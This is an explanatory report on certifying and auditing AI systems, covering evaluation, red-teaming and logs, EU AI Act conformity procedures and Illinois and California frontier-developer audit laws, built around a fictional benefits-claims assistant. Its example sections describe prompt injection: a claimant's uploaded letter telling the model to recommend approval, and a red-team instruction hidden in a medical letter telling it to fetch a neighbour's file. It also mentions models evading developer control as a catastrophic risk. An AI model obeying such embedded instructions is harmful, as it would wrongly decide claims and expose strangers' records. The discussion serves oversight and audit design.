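# Using evaluations, red-teaming and logs in AI certification and third-party audits

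## What certification and audit are, and what the three methods add

Certification and auditing are ways for outsiders to check whether a product, company or statement meets requirements set in advance. Governments and buyers have long relied on them for medical devices, food and company accounts, and many now want them for artificial intelligence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, argues that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, financial statements or food supply chains.

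Such checks are called conformity assessment, which covers any procedure for showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. An audit is a systematic, documented check of evidence against stated criteria. Certification is a third party's written statement, valid for a set period, that its subject meets stated requirements. An audit often comes before a certificate, but some audits produce only a report of findings. Most of this vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO does not issue certificates itself, so a company that wants one has to go to an external certification body.

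Much of the evidence about an AI system comes from repeatable tests (evaluation), deliberate attempts to make the system fail (red-teaming) and automatic records of its use (logging).

### A fictional benefits assistant

A software vendor might build an assistant on another company's general-purpose language model and sell it to a public agency to help decide benefit claims. The assistant reads the claim file, which includes forms, payslips and medical letters. It can look up earnings or earlier claims in the agency's databases, and it drafts a decision with reasons. A caseworker then signs or changes the draft.

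Some possible failures are ordinary mistakes, such as a misread payslip that leads to a wrongful refusal. Others involve an adversary, such as a claimant who uploads a letter containing a sentence that tells the model to recommend approval. The vendor has an incentive to call the product accurate and secure, and the agency wants to know whether that is true. The claimants, who had no part in the purchase, bear the consequences of errors.

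### From legal requirement to certificate

Suppose a law requires systems of this kind to be accurate enough for their purpose. "Accurate enough" is too vague to test, so a standard turns it into a requirement that can be checked, for instance that the vendor measure wrongful refusals on a representative sample of past claims. The vendor gathers evidence that it meets the standard, and an assessor examines that evidence and may run further tests. If the certifier finds the evidence sufficient, it issues a certificate, which the vendor can show to the agency and to the public authority that enforces the law.

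A fault early in this chain affects every later step. If the standard lets the vendor choose which errors to count, neither a diligent assessor nor a genuine certificate will correct that. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, also gives no contractual or other legal guarantee by itself, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it.

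Someone also has to check the assessor. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent and impartial. In *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC describe a system with five levels. Level 1 contains the rules for accreditation bodies, levels 2 to 4 contain the rules for assessors, and level 5 is the object being assessed. In the example, the vendor is responsible only for level 5.

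The standards for assessors are easy to confuse with the standards for the companies they assess. ISO publishes both, and both contain requirements on staff competence, internal audit and corrective action, as the US standards institute ANSI notes in *ISO Management System Standards vs. Conformity Assessment Standards (Part 1)*. CEN and CENELEC match five of the assessors' standards to work on AI:

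- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that certify management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17025 governs testing and calibration laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17020 governs inspection bodies, which examine an item and judge whether it conforms.
- ISO/IEC 17029 governs bodies that check claims.

Two of these standards are changing. A new edition of the inspection standard, ISO's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies performing inspection* (2026), came out in March 2026. The product-certification standard dates from 2012, and the German standards body, DIN, opened a final draft of the replacement, *Conformity assessment* (2026), for comment until 28 October 2026.

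ISO also classifies checks by who does them. A first-party check is one the vendor does on its own assistant. If the agency tests the assistant before buying it, that is a second-party check, because the agency has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the vendor and has no such interest. Only third parties certify, and the vendor's own statement of conformity is called a declaration.

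Under these definitions, a consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is still making a first-party check. Likewise, an outside red team that works to the vendor's brief and on its terms is not a third party, even though another company employs its members.

The usual argument for third-party assessment is that outside assessors have fewer conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes this argument, and adds that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Independence does not solve this problem, because even an impartial auditor will get poor results from a poor test.

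### Model, system, company and claim

"Has anyone audited the AI?" can refer to at least four objects, and evidence about one of them often says little about the rest.

The model is the trained network. A laboratory could test it alone by asking it questions about benefit law and scoring the answers. The system the agency uses consists of the model, the vendor's instructions, the database connections, the screen the caseworker sees and whatever the caseworker does with the draft. A model that never discloses personal data in a laboratory chat can still fetch a stranger's records once it is part of the assistant, if someone set the database permissions too loosely.

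An assessor can also separately examine a company's management processes, including who is responsible for risk, how staff decide that a version is ready for release, and what they do after an incident.

The narrowest object of assessment is a single claim, such as the vendor's statement that fewer than 2% of drafts wrongly recommended refusal in its last round of tests. ISO's *Conformity assessment — General principles and requirements for validation and verification bodies* (2019) distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim is truthful, from validation, which confirms that a claim about intended future use is plausible. A verifier could confirm the 2% figure. A forecast that the rate will stay below 2% next year, after the agency extends the assistant to a new benefit, would need validation, which can confirm only that the forecast is plausible. In both cases the vendor chooses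 the claim, which can be true and still leave out a great deal.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the risk of a whole from a partial unit of analysis, such as one component tested in isolation. They want auditors of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to look at the entire organisation, partly because a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside customer. They hold that an audit of a company building on a frontier model, such as the benefits assistant's vendor, is fully credible only if someone has audited that model or system too. But the agency would learn nothing about the vendor's database permissions from even an excellent audit of the model's developer, so the proposal also calls for separate assessments at the point of deployment.

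### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

People most easily confuse certification of a company with certification of its AI system when a vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to govern its work with AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind and counts 38 controls under nine objectives in its main annex. A control is any measure that changes or maintains a risk, such as a review before release.

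India adopted the text without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Anyone who reads it with the benefits assistant in mind will notice how much the vendor decides for itself:

- The vendor draws the boundary of the management system, so the agency has to check that the assistant falls inside it.
- The vendor sets the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks.
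- The vendor selects the controls. It must compare its selection with the annex and justify what it leaves out, but it need not use every control there.
- The vendor defines how it will test the system and what counts as a pass. The guidance mentions acceptable error rates and gives no figure.
- The vendor must keep event logs at least while the system is in use, and has to determine in which other phases to keep them.

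If the system then misses its own criteria, the guidance advises the organisation to reconsider or manage the deficiencies. This may include reconsidering the performance requirements.

Two vendors could both conform to the standard even if one tolerates a wrongful refusal in 1 of every 100 test files and the other in 1 of every 10, as long as each records its reasons, runs its tests, reviews the results and corrects its lapses. An auditor might well question the second vendor's reasoning, since the standard requires the vendor to assess the consequences for individuals, but the standard sets no maximum rate of wrongful refusals that the auditor could use to overrule it.

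Recent commentators read ISO/IEC 42001 similarly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the certificate as evidence of a documented, audited process for handling AI risks, not evidence that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. It adds that ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for the bodies that issue these certificates, makes the same point. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that certification does not automatically bring compliance with the EU's AI Act. It contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that assessors use to examine the technical properties of one application at a time.

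In an older parallel from food safety, IAF and ISO's *Joint IAF ISO Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000* states that certifying a food company to ISO 22000, the industry's management-system standard, does not certify its products or mean that it will never have to recall any.

There is a serious argument for assessing how a vendor develops and monitors its software. CEN and CENELEC recount that, under Europe's earlier medical-device rules, assessors expected makers of software devices to submit their full quality system to assessment. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so the assessors relied on how the company developed the software and monitored it after release. The argument applies at least as strongly to a language model, which accepts almost any text as input. A sound management process is a good reason to expect the vendor to notice and fix problems, but a much weaker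 reason to believe that the present version refuses claims correctly. To judge that, the agency needs evidence of the assistant's behaviour.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) sensibly recommends building a red-team programme into the operation, performance-evaluation and improvement parts of an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, so that it continues when staff or suppliers change. The review also calls the output "certification-grade evidence", which overstates what certification would show. A management-system auditor would confirm that the vendor runs attacks and follows up the findings, but assessing the quality of those attacks is a separate technical judgement.

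### Limited and reasonable assurance

Audits of the same claim can justify very different degrees of confidence in it, and accountants have standard terms for these. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states the conclusion positively, for example, that the vendor's reported error rate is correct in all material respects. This gives high confidence but never certainty. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, relying mainly on enquiries and analysis of the figures, and states the conclusion negatively, for example, that nothing came to light to suggest the reported rate is materially wrong.

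For the 2% claim, limited assurance might involve interviewing the vendor's testers and checking that the totals add up. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably want to rerun a sample of the tests, trace scores back to the assistant's drafts, and confirm that the tested version is the one the agency uses. A reader who sees only "independently assured" cannot tell which of these took place. The level of assurance describes confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor can have reasonable assurance that a system is bad.

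Brundage and colleagues propose their own scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-1 with the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 uses more non-public information and also considers risks across the company, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. In their January 2026 proposal, they judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

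### What evaluation, red-teaming and logging each show

An evaluation is a repeatable test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It shows how often something happens under test. The vendor might run the assistant on 1,000 closed claims for which experts have agreed the right outcome, and find 30 wrongful refusals. That gives a rate of 3% for claims like those, on that version, with those settings. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of a system or of the company behind it.)

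In red-teaming, people or software act as adversaries and look for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. For example, testers might hide an instruction in a medical letter telling the assistant to look up a neighbour's file. One success proves that the attack is possible, but not how often it would happen in real use, because real attackers choose their moments and repeat what works. If a red team finds nothing, that shows only that this team did not find a successful attack with the time and access it had.

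A log is a record, made automatically while a system runs, of what it did and in what circumstances. An auditor can use it to learn which files the assistant read, which databases it called, what it drafted and whether the caseworker changed the draft. Logs cover real claims, which no test does, but they are available only after the event and contain only what someone set the system to record. A log will show that the assistant drafted a refusal on a given day, but somebody has to decide the claim again to learn whether the refusal was wrong.

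Evaluations and logs fit easily into the older vocabulary of certification and audit. Evaluation is close to what ISO calls testing, which is determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure, and logs are a natural source of evidence for verifying claims about past events. Red-teaming fits less neatly because its results depend so much on the skill and imagination of the people doing it, and a rule that only requires "adversarial testing" leaves the assessor with little to check.

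The methods are more useful together. Once the red team finds the medical letter trick, the vendor can test every new version for it. Auditors can search the logs for database calls unrelated to the claim being processed, which may reveal that someone has already used the trick. They can also compare the logs with the test set. If a third of real files contain handwritten letters but almost none of the 1,000 test claims did, the 3% figure comes from a different mix of claims from the one the agency handles.

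## Certifying a system before it is sold: the European procedure

The law governing the sale determines whether any outsider examines the vendor's test results, red-team reports and logs beforehand. In the European Union, that law is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that bans a few uses of AI and whose requirements mostly concern "high-risk" systems. A company must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The Act calls this company the provider (the vendor in the running example) and the organisation that uses the system the deployer (the agency).

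The benefits assistant almost certainly counts as high-risk, but the Act does not require an outside assessor. The vendor itself assesses the product and signs the declaration.

### Which procedure applies

An AI system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Deciding who gets public benefits, for example, falls under essential services. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU law regulates, but only if that law requires a third-party assessment.

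Annex III systems can be exempt if they do not materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. The vendor might claim this exemption because a caseworker signs every decision. That argument is weak for a tool that drafts the decision and the reasons for it, but would be stronger for one that only sorted incoming letters by claim number. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning, register the system, and show authorities the document if they ask.

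Article 43 then determines which procedure applies. It refers to harmonised standards and common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Common specifications are adopted by the Commission where suitable standards are missing. Any outside assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under EU law.

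| Type of system | Procedure | Notified body involved? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | Only under Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| Any other biometric system | Annex VII | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| All other Annex III uses, including the benefits assistant | Annex VI | No | 2 December 2027 |
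| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The product law's own procedure, with AI requirements added | Depends on the product law | 2 August 2028 |

Biometric systems here are those used for remote identification (such as finding a face in a crowd), sorting people by their bodily features, or emotion recognition. Special rules apply when police, immigration or asylum authorities use these systems. If a system is both part of a regulated product and on the Annex III list, the provider follows the procedure in the law covering that product.

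Cars and aircraft fall outside Article 43 altogether. For these sectors, EU legislators plan to write corresponding AI requirements into the sectors' own laws.

### Internal control, step by step

The Act's name for the Annex VI procedure is internal control. The provider carries out every step itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. This system is the provider's set of procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting.
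2. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. It checks that its design and development process, and its monitoring of the system after release, match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. ISO calls this a first-party declaration, so an agency official who sees the CE marking on the assistant knows only that the vendor has declared it compliant.

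In the vendor's test, the rate of wrongful refusals was 3%. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and under Annex VI the vendor decides whether 3% is appropriate and records why. Nobody else has to agree before the sale, but a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, can later demand the documentation and challenge the vendor's conclusion.

The vendor cannot document an underlying model it did not build, so it also depends on the company that trained the model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act so that breaches of this duty can lead to fines. It also changed who supervises some systems. The Commission's AI Office would supervise the benefits assistant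 if the model's developer sold it, but a national authority remains responsible because a separate vendor built it.

### Assessment by a notified body, step by step

The Annex VII procedure contains the same two objects of assessment, the quality management system and the technical documentation, but an outsider examines both:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and submits documentation on its quality management system and on each AI system it wants covered.
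2. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision.
3. The notified body examines the technical documentation, with rights of access to data and, in some cases, to the model. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
4. If the AI system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.
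5. After approval, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again during those audits.

The duty in step 3 to run tests is the largest difference from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Step 5 has no equivalent in Annex VI, where the provider assesses its quality management system once, before the sale.

The provider must also tell the notified body about planned changes to the quality management system and about changes to the AI system that could affect compliance.

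### AI inside regulated products

For AI in products, the EU reuses the assessment procedures in existing product laws so that manufacturers do not have to go through two procedures. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works. Jacobs, Kuch and their two colleagues write in their own names, but all four work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, and might be expected to favour outside assessment. Much of their argument, however, rests on a table of the procedures a manufacturer may choose for each category of product, which anyone can check against the laws.

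Most EU product laws take their procedures from a common set of modules, lettered A to H. Under Module A the manufacturer does everything itself. Under Module B a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and under Module C the manufacturer then confirms that each unit matches the specimen. Under Module H a notified body audits the manufacturer's whole quality system. A variant, H1, adds an examination of the design and closely resembles Annex VII. Jacobs and colleagues found H1 in only two of these laws, those on lifts and cableways. Many manufacturers can choose combinations such as B and C, in which nobody outside the company audits the quality system.

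Modules B and C make sense for a mechanical part, because the thousandth unit should behave like the specimen. Some AI systems, however, continue to learn after release, and one that learns from its own past decisions may grow more biased over time without any fault in production. Others are so opaque that an inspector cannot predict their behaviour by examining them. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that a single inspection of such a system is inconclusive unless the assessor also keeps checking it after release and examines how the company handles unexpected behaviour. Their argument is strongest for systems that continue to learn and weaker for a fixed model in a device with a narrow task, although even there the patients or surroundings can change.

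When Jacobs and colleagues wrote, Article 43(3) added an examination of the AI's technical documentation to the borrowed procedures, but no audit of the quality management system. The Commission had proposed adding that audit in the Omnibus, but its draft also deleted the provisions on examining the documentation and testing the system. They warned that this would create the opposite problem, because if a manufacturer chose Module H, an assessor could review the organisation without ever testing the AI.

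The journal accepted their paper in March 2026, before the final Omnibus of 8 July, and published it on 17 July. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. Its new Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system, keeps the provisions on documentation and testing, and adds the periodic audits from Annex VII. For products that go through a notified body, this resolves the paper's main criticism of the procedures, including its warning about the Commission's draft.

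The new text is less clear about manufacturers that can avoid a notified body. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. On a literal reading of the Act, a toy with an AI safety component would then not be high-risk, because the toy law would not require a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argued that the toy stays high-risk whichever procedure its maker chooses, and the Commission took the same position in draft guidelines of May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

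The Omnibus confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself require the maker to use a notified body. To assess its own product, the maker must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. But the same article calls for the quality management system to be assessed under provisions that assume a notified body, and it does not specify who does this assessment when no notified body is involved.

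Other gaps that Jacobs and colleagues identified remain open. If a product law does not require outside assessment, AI in the product is not classed as high-risk, even if the AI itself makes the product more dangerous. Their most worrying example is custom-made medical devices. Software made to order for a patient may inform treatment decisions in which an error could kill, yet the medical-device rules exempt most custom-made devices from third-party assessment. The AI in those exempt devices is therefore also exempt from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this gap, which the Omnibus left unchanged.

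It did move machinery into the same group as cars and aircraft, products whose own laws will contain the AI requirements. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases. Much will depend on how strictly it judges equivalence, since most of these product laws were written before the AI Act and without AI in mind.

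### Why the dates moved

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later. Six days before the first date, the Omnibus entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. According to its recitals, the rules were postponed because standards, common specifications, guidance, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late. The legislators thought that applying the rules on time would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified.

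The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the vendor sells its first copy of the benefits assistant in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling identical copies until August 2030 without completing even the Annex VI procedure. This gives the vendor an incentive to launch early. But few AI products stay unchanged for that long, and replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change.

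### Presumption of conformity and EN 18286

The missing standards caused so much delay because standards gain legal effect once the Commission cites them in the Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's guidance on AI standards explains that this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to the public authority, which has to disprove conformity. An authority could do so by showing that the provider did not fully follow the standard, or that the provider's system breaks the law despite following it.

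Following the standards is voluntary, but a provider that meets the Act's requirements in another way has to show that its method is good enough.

So far the AI Act has one harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, which sets requirements for the quality management system mandated by Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service updated in late October 2026, also lists one harmonised standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as still in development.

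The table of contents in the October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards reproduces, lists clauses on verification and validation, data management, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system may affect. In this draft, "quality" means compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers.

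This definition separates EN 18286 from ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company sets many of its own objectives. The European Commission requested a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system in the Act. If the benefits assistant's vendor already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it can reuse much of that work, and the draft of EN 18286 includes a table showing how the two standards correspond. But the certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

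The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so a vendor that follows EN 18286 can rely on it for its quality management system but not for the assistant's accuracy or resistance to attack. If an authority questions the 3% rate of wrongful refusals, the vendor has to defend the figure without help from any harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates the effect of one standard from a much longer list.

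The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas. Besides quality management, these are:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, for delivery by April 2025. The European Parliament notes that the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Developers of these models can follow a voluntary code of practice, but doing so does not give them a presumption of conformity.

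Until more standards are available, biometric providers cannot use the internal control option that Article 43 offers them. That option is open only to providers that fully apply standards or common specifications for the requirements on the AI system itself, whereas EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation. If nothing else is in place by December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system in the table above will need a notified body. Toy makers that want to assess their own AI-equipped products face the same obstacle.

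The Omnibus confirms that authorities should treat a system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to it and it meets that law's essential requirements. This holds only as far as the provider's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

The standards will settle much of what "accurate enough" means in practice, so it matters who writes them. Experts from industry, academia and civil society draft them in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Commission officials observe the drafting and review the result before citing it. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it is contentious whether the process is open and democratic enough, and whether technical standards can express fundamental rights at all. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make this work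 more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Self-assessment or an outside assessor

The first argument for letting vendors assess themselves is that qualified assessors are scarce. The legislators explain in the Act's recitals that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience in product safety, whereas systems such as the benefits assistant pose different risks. Capacity is still a concern in 2026. The Omnibus lets notified bodies from the product sectors assess AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, if authorities have already checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. They may be able to assess the AI in a pacemaker, but they have no particular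 knowledge of benefit law.

Under the EU's new designation rules, each notified body receives codes for the kinds of AI it may assess, and the Commission lists the bodies in its public NANDO database. The codes cover AI in products, biometrics, and technologies such as generative and agentic AI, but there are none for systems used in benefits, hiring or education. A vendor therefore could not get a notified body's certificate under the Act for its benefits assistant, even if it wanted one. It could buy a private certificate, but that would not replace the Annex VI procedure.

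Speed is another argument for self-assessment. A vendor might update the assistant every month. Under internal control, the vendor can rerun its 1,000 test claims, review the results and release the update the same day, whereas a notified body would need time to examine any change that could affect compliance. Outside assessment also costs money, which is hardest on small companies. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules advises legislators to choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards.

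The vendor, however, gains from a lenient reading of "appropriate" accuracy. Under Annex VI, no outside body assesses the assistant before the sale or audits it periodically afterwards. The vendor must monitor the assistant in use, but designs the monitoring itself. An authority might not step in until the assistant has already refused people money they were entitled to. Most of the standards that could narrow the vendor's discretion are unfinished, so self-assessment is harder to defend now than it would be with a detailed standard on accuracy.

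Providers choose and pay their notified bodies, so using an outside assessor would still leave some conflicts of interest. Scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private assessors hired this way. Even so, a notified body must run its own tests when the provider's are inadequate, while nobody is required to do this for the benefits assistant before it goes on sale. The agency can fill part of the gap through its purchasing contract, for instance by requiring an independent test on a sample of its own closed claims.

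Article 43 allows the Commission to change this arrangement by extending Annex VII to the other Annex III uses, without a new law from Parliament and the Council. The Commission must consider how well internal control has protected people and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra assessments. To judge how well people have been protected, it will need independent checks on many self-assessed systems, because vendors' own files will nearly always conclude that the product conforms.

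## Auditing a frontier developer: laws and proposals compared

The EU procedure examines one product, mostly before its first sale. This works better for the benefits assistant than for the company that trained the language model inside it. Such a company keeps releasing new models, so a single inspection would soon be out of date, and its staff may use a model long before any customer does. Some lawmakers therefore want outsiders to check the company itself repeatedly.

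Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier AI developers. California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. The EU relies on a code that developers sign voluntarily, and the US federal government tests some models before release under an arrangement it describes as voluntary.

### Whom the Illinois act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer and has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The audit requirement applies only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

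The vendor of the benefits assistant does not train such a model, so the act does not apply to it. The developer of the underlying model may well have to undergo an audit, but the auditor would not look for wrongful refusals, because the act is about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

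### The annual audit

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which is its own set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, the security of unreleased models, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

The audit duty begins on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later. Each year the developer must hire a competent auditor with no financial interest in it, and give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor then writes a report that contains:

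- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for complying better
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have
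- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. As the act is worded, these two offices get a redacted version even if they request the report. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the two offices to obtain some unredacted reports.

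The Illinois act limits the audit to Section 10, which contains the rules on the framework, transparency reports for new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements. The audit does not cover the duty to report critical incidents within 72 hours, which is in Section 15, or the whistleblower protections in Section 20. An auditor would still see something of how the company handles incidents, because the framework must cover that, but need not check whether each report reached the state on time. Some summaries suggest a broader audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, and the law firm Cooley describes it similarly.

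The act also does not specify how much work an audit involves. It requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any, and does not say whether the auditor must provide limited or reasonable assurance. A reader would have to judge how thorough the audit was from the description of its methods, parts of which the developer may be able to redact.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These violations include failing to have an audit or publish a required document, making misleading statements, and breaking the developer's own framework. The emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file a yearly statement of its ownership and contacts or to correct false information in it. An unfavourable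 audit report could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke its framework, but the report is not itself a violation and gives nobody the power to stop a model's release.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers, so fines alone are unlikely to change how such a company behaves. Public embarrassment, worried customers and lawsuits under other laws probably matter more, and all of these depend on how much of the report is left unredacted.

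### Keeping a framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test a model on 20 tasks involved in making a dangerous pathogen, and to delay release if the model completes more than 10. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test, what the score was and who approved the release. If the model completed 12 tasks and the developer released it anyway, the auditor should report a deviation.

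Compliance doesn't show that 10 is a sensible limit, that these are the right tasks, or that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability. The Illinois act requires a developer to describe how it sets its thresholds, but doesn't set any. If the company had written 18 into its framework instead of 10, it could have released the same model and complied. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness because it lets a vendor choose its own criteria for acceptable risk. The recommendations in the Illinois audit report are supposed to address how to comply better, so the auditor has no clear duty to mention that a threshold is reckless.

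This arrangement also makes precise promises risky for a developer. If the company with the 20-task test breaks its framework, anyone can see it, but a breach of a promise to do "appropriate testing" is hard to identify. Publication partly counters this incentive to be vague, because researchers and journalists can compare frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but this requirement does not constrain a company whose framework had no precise promises to weaken.

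The best argument for letting developers design their own practices is that nobody yet knows enough to set those practices in law. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's frontier AI law that the Carnegie Endowment first published, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but serious harm may occur first if they wait. The California law addresses this by letting developers, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

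That is a good reason not to write "10 out of 20" into a statute, but a much weaker reason to keep auditors from commenting on the threshold. An auditor's criticism does not bind anyone, and it would give legislators some of the evidence they lack.

### California's rules for auditors

*Trust but Verify* examines California's *SB 53*, which took effect in 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and give the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Neither law requires an independent audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), advocates pushed for outside oversight in both states, but neither final law included it.

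In September 2026 California approached the problem from the auditors' side, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day:

- **AB 1405** creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering and meeting rules on independence and reporting. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law on AI.
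- **SB 813** creates a higher, voluntary tier. The state will designate auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

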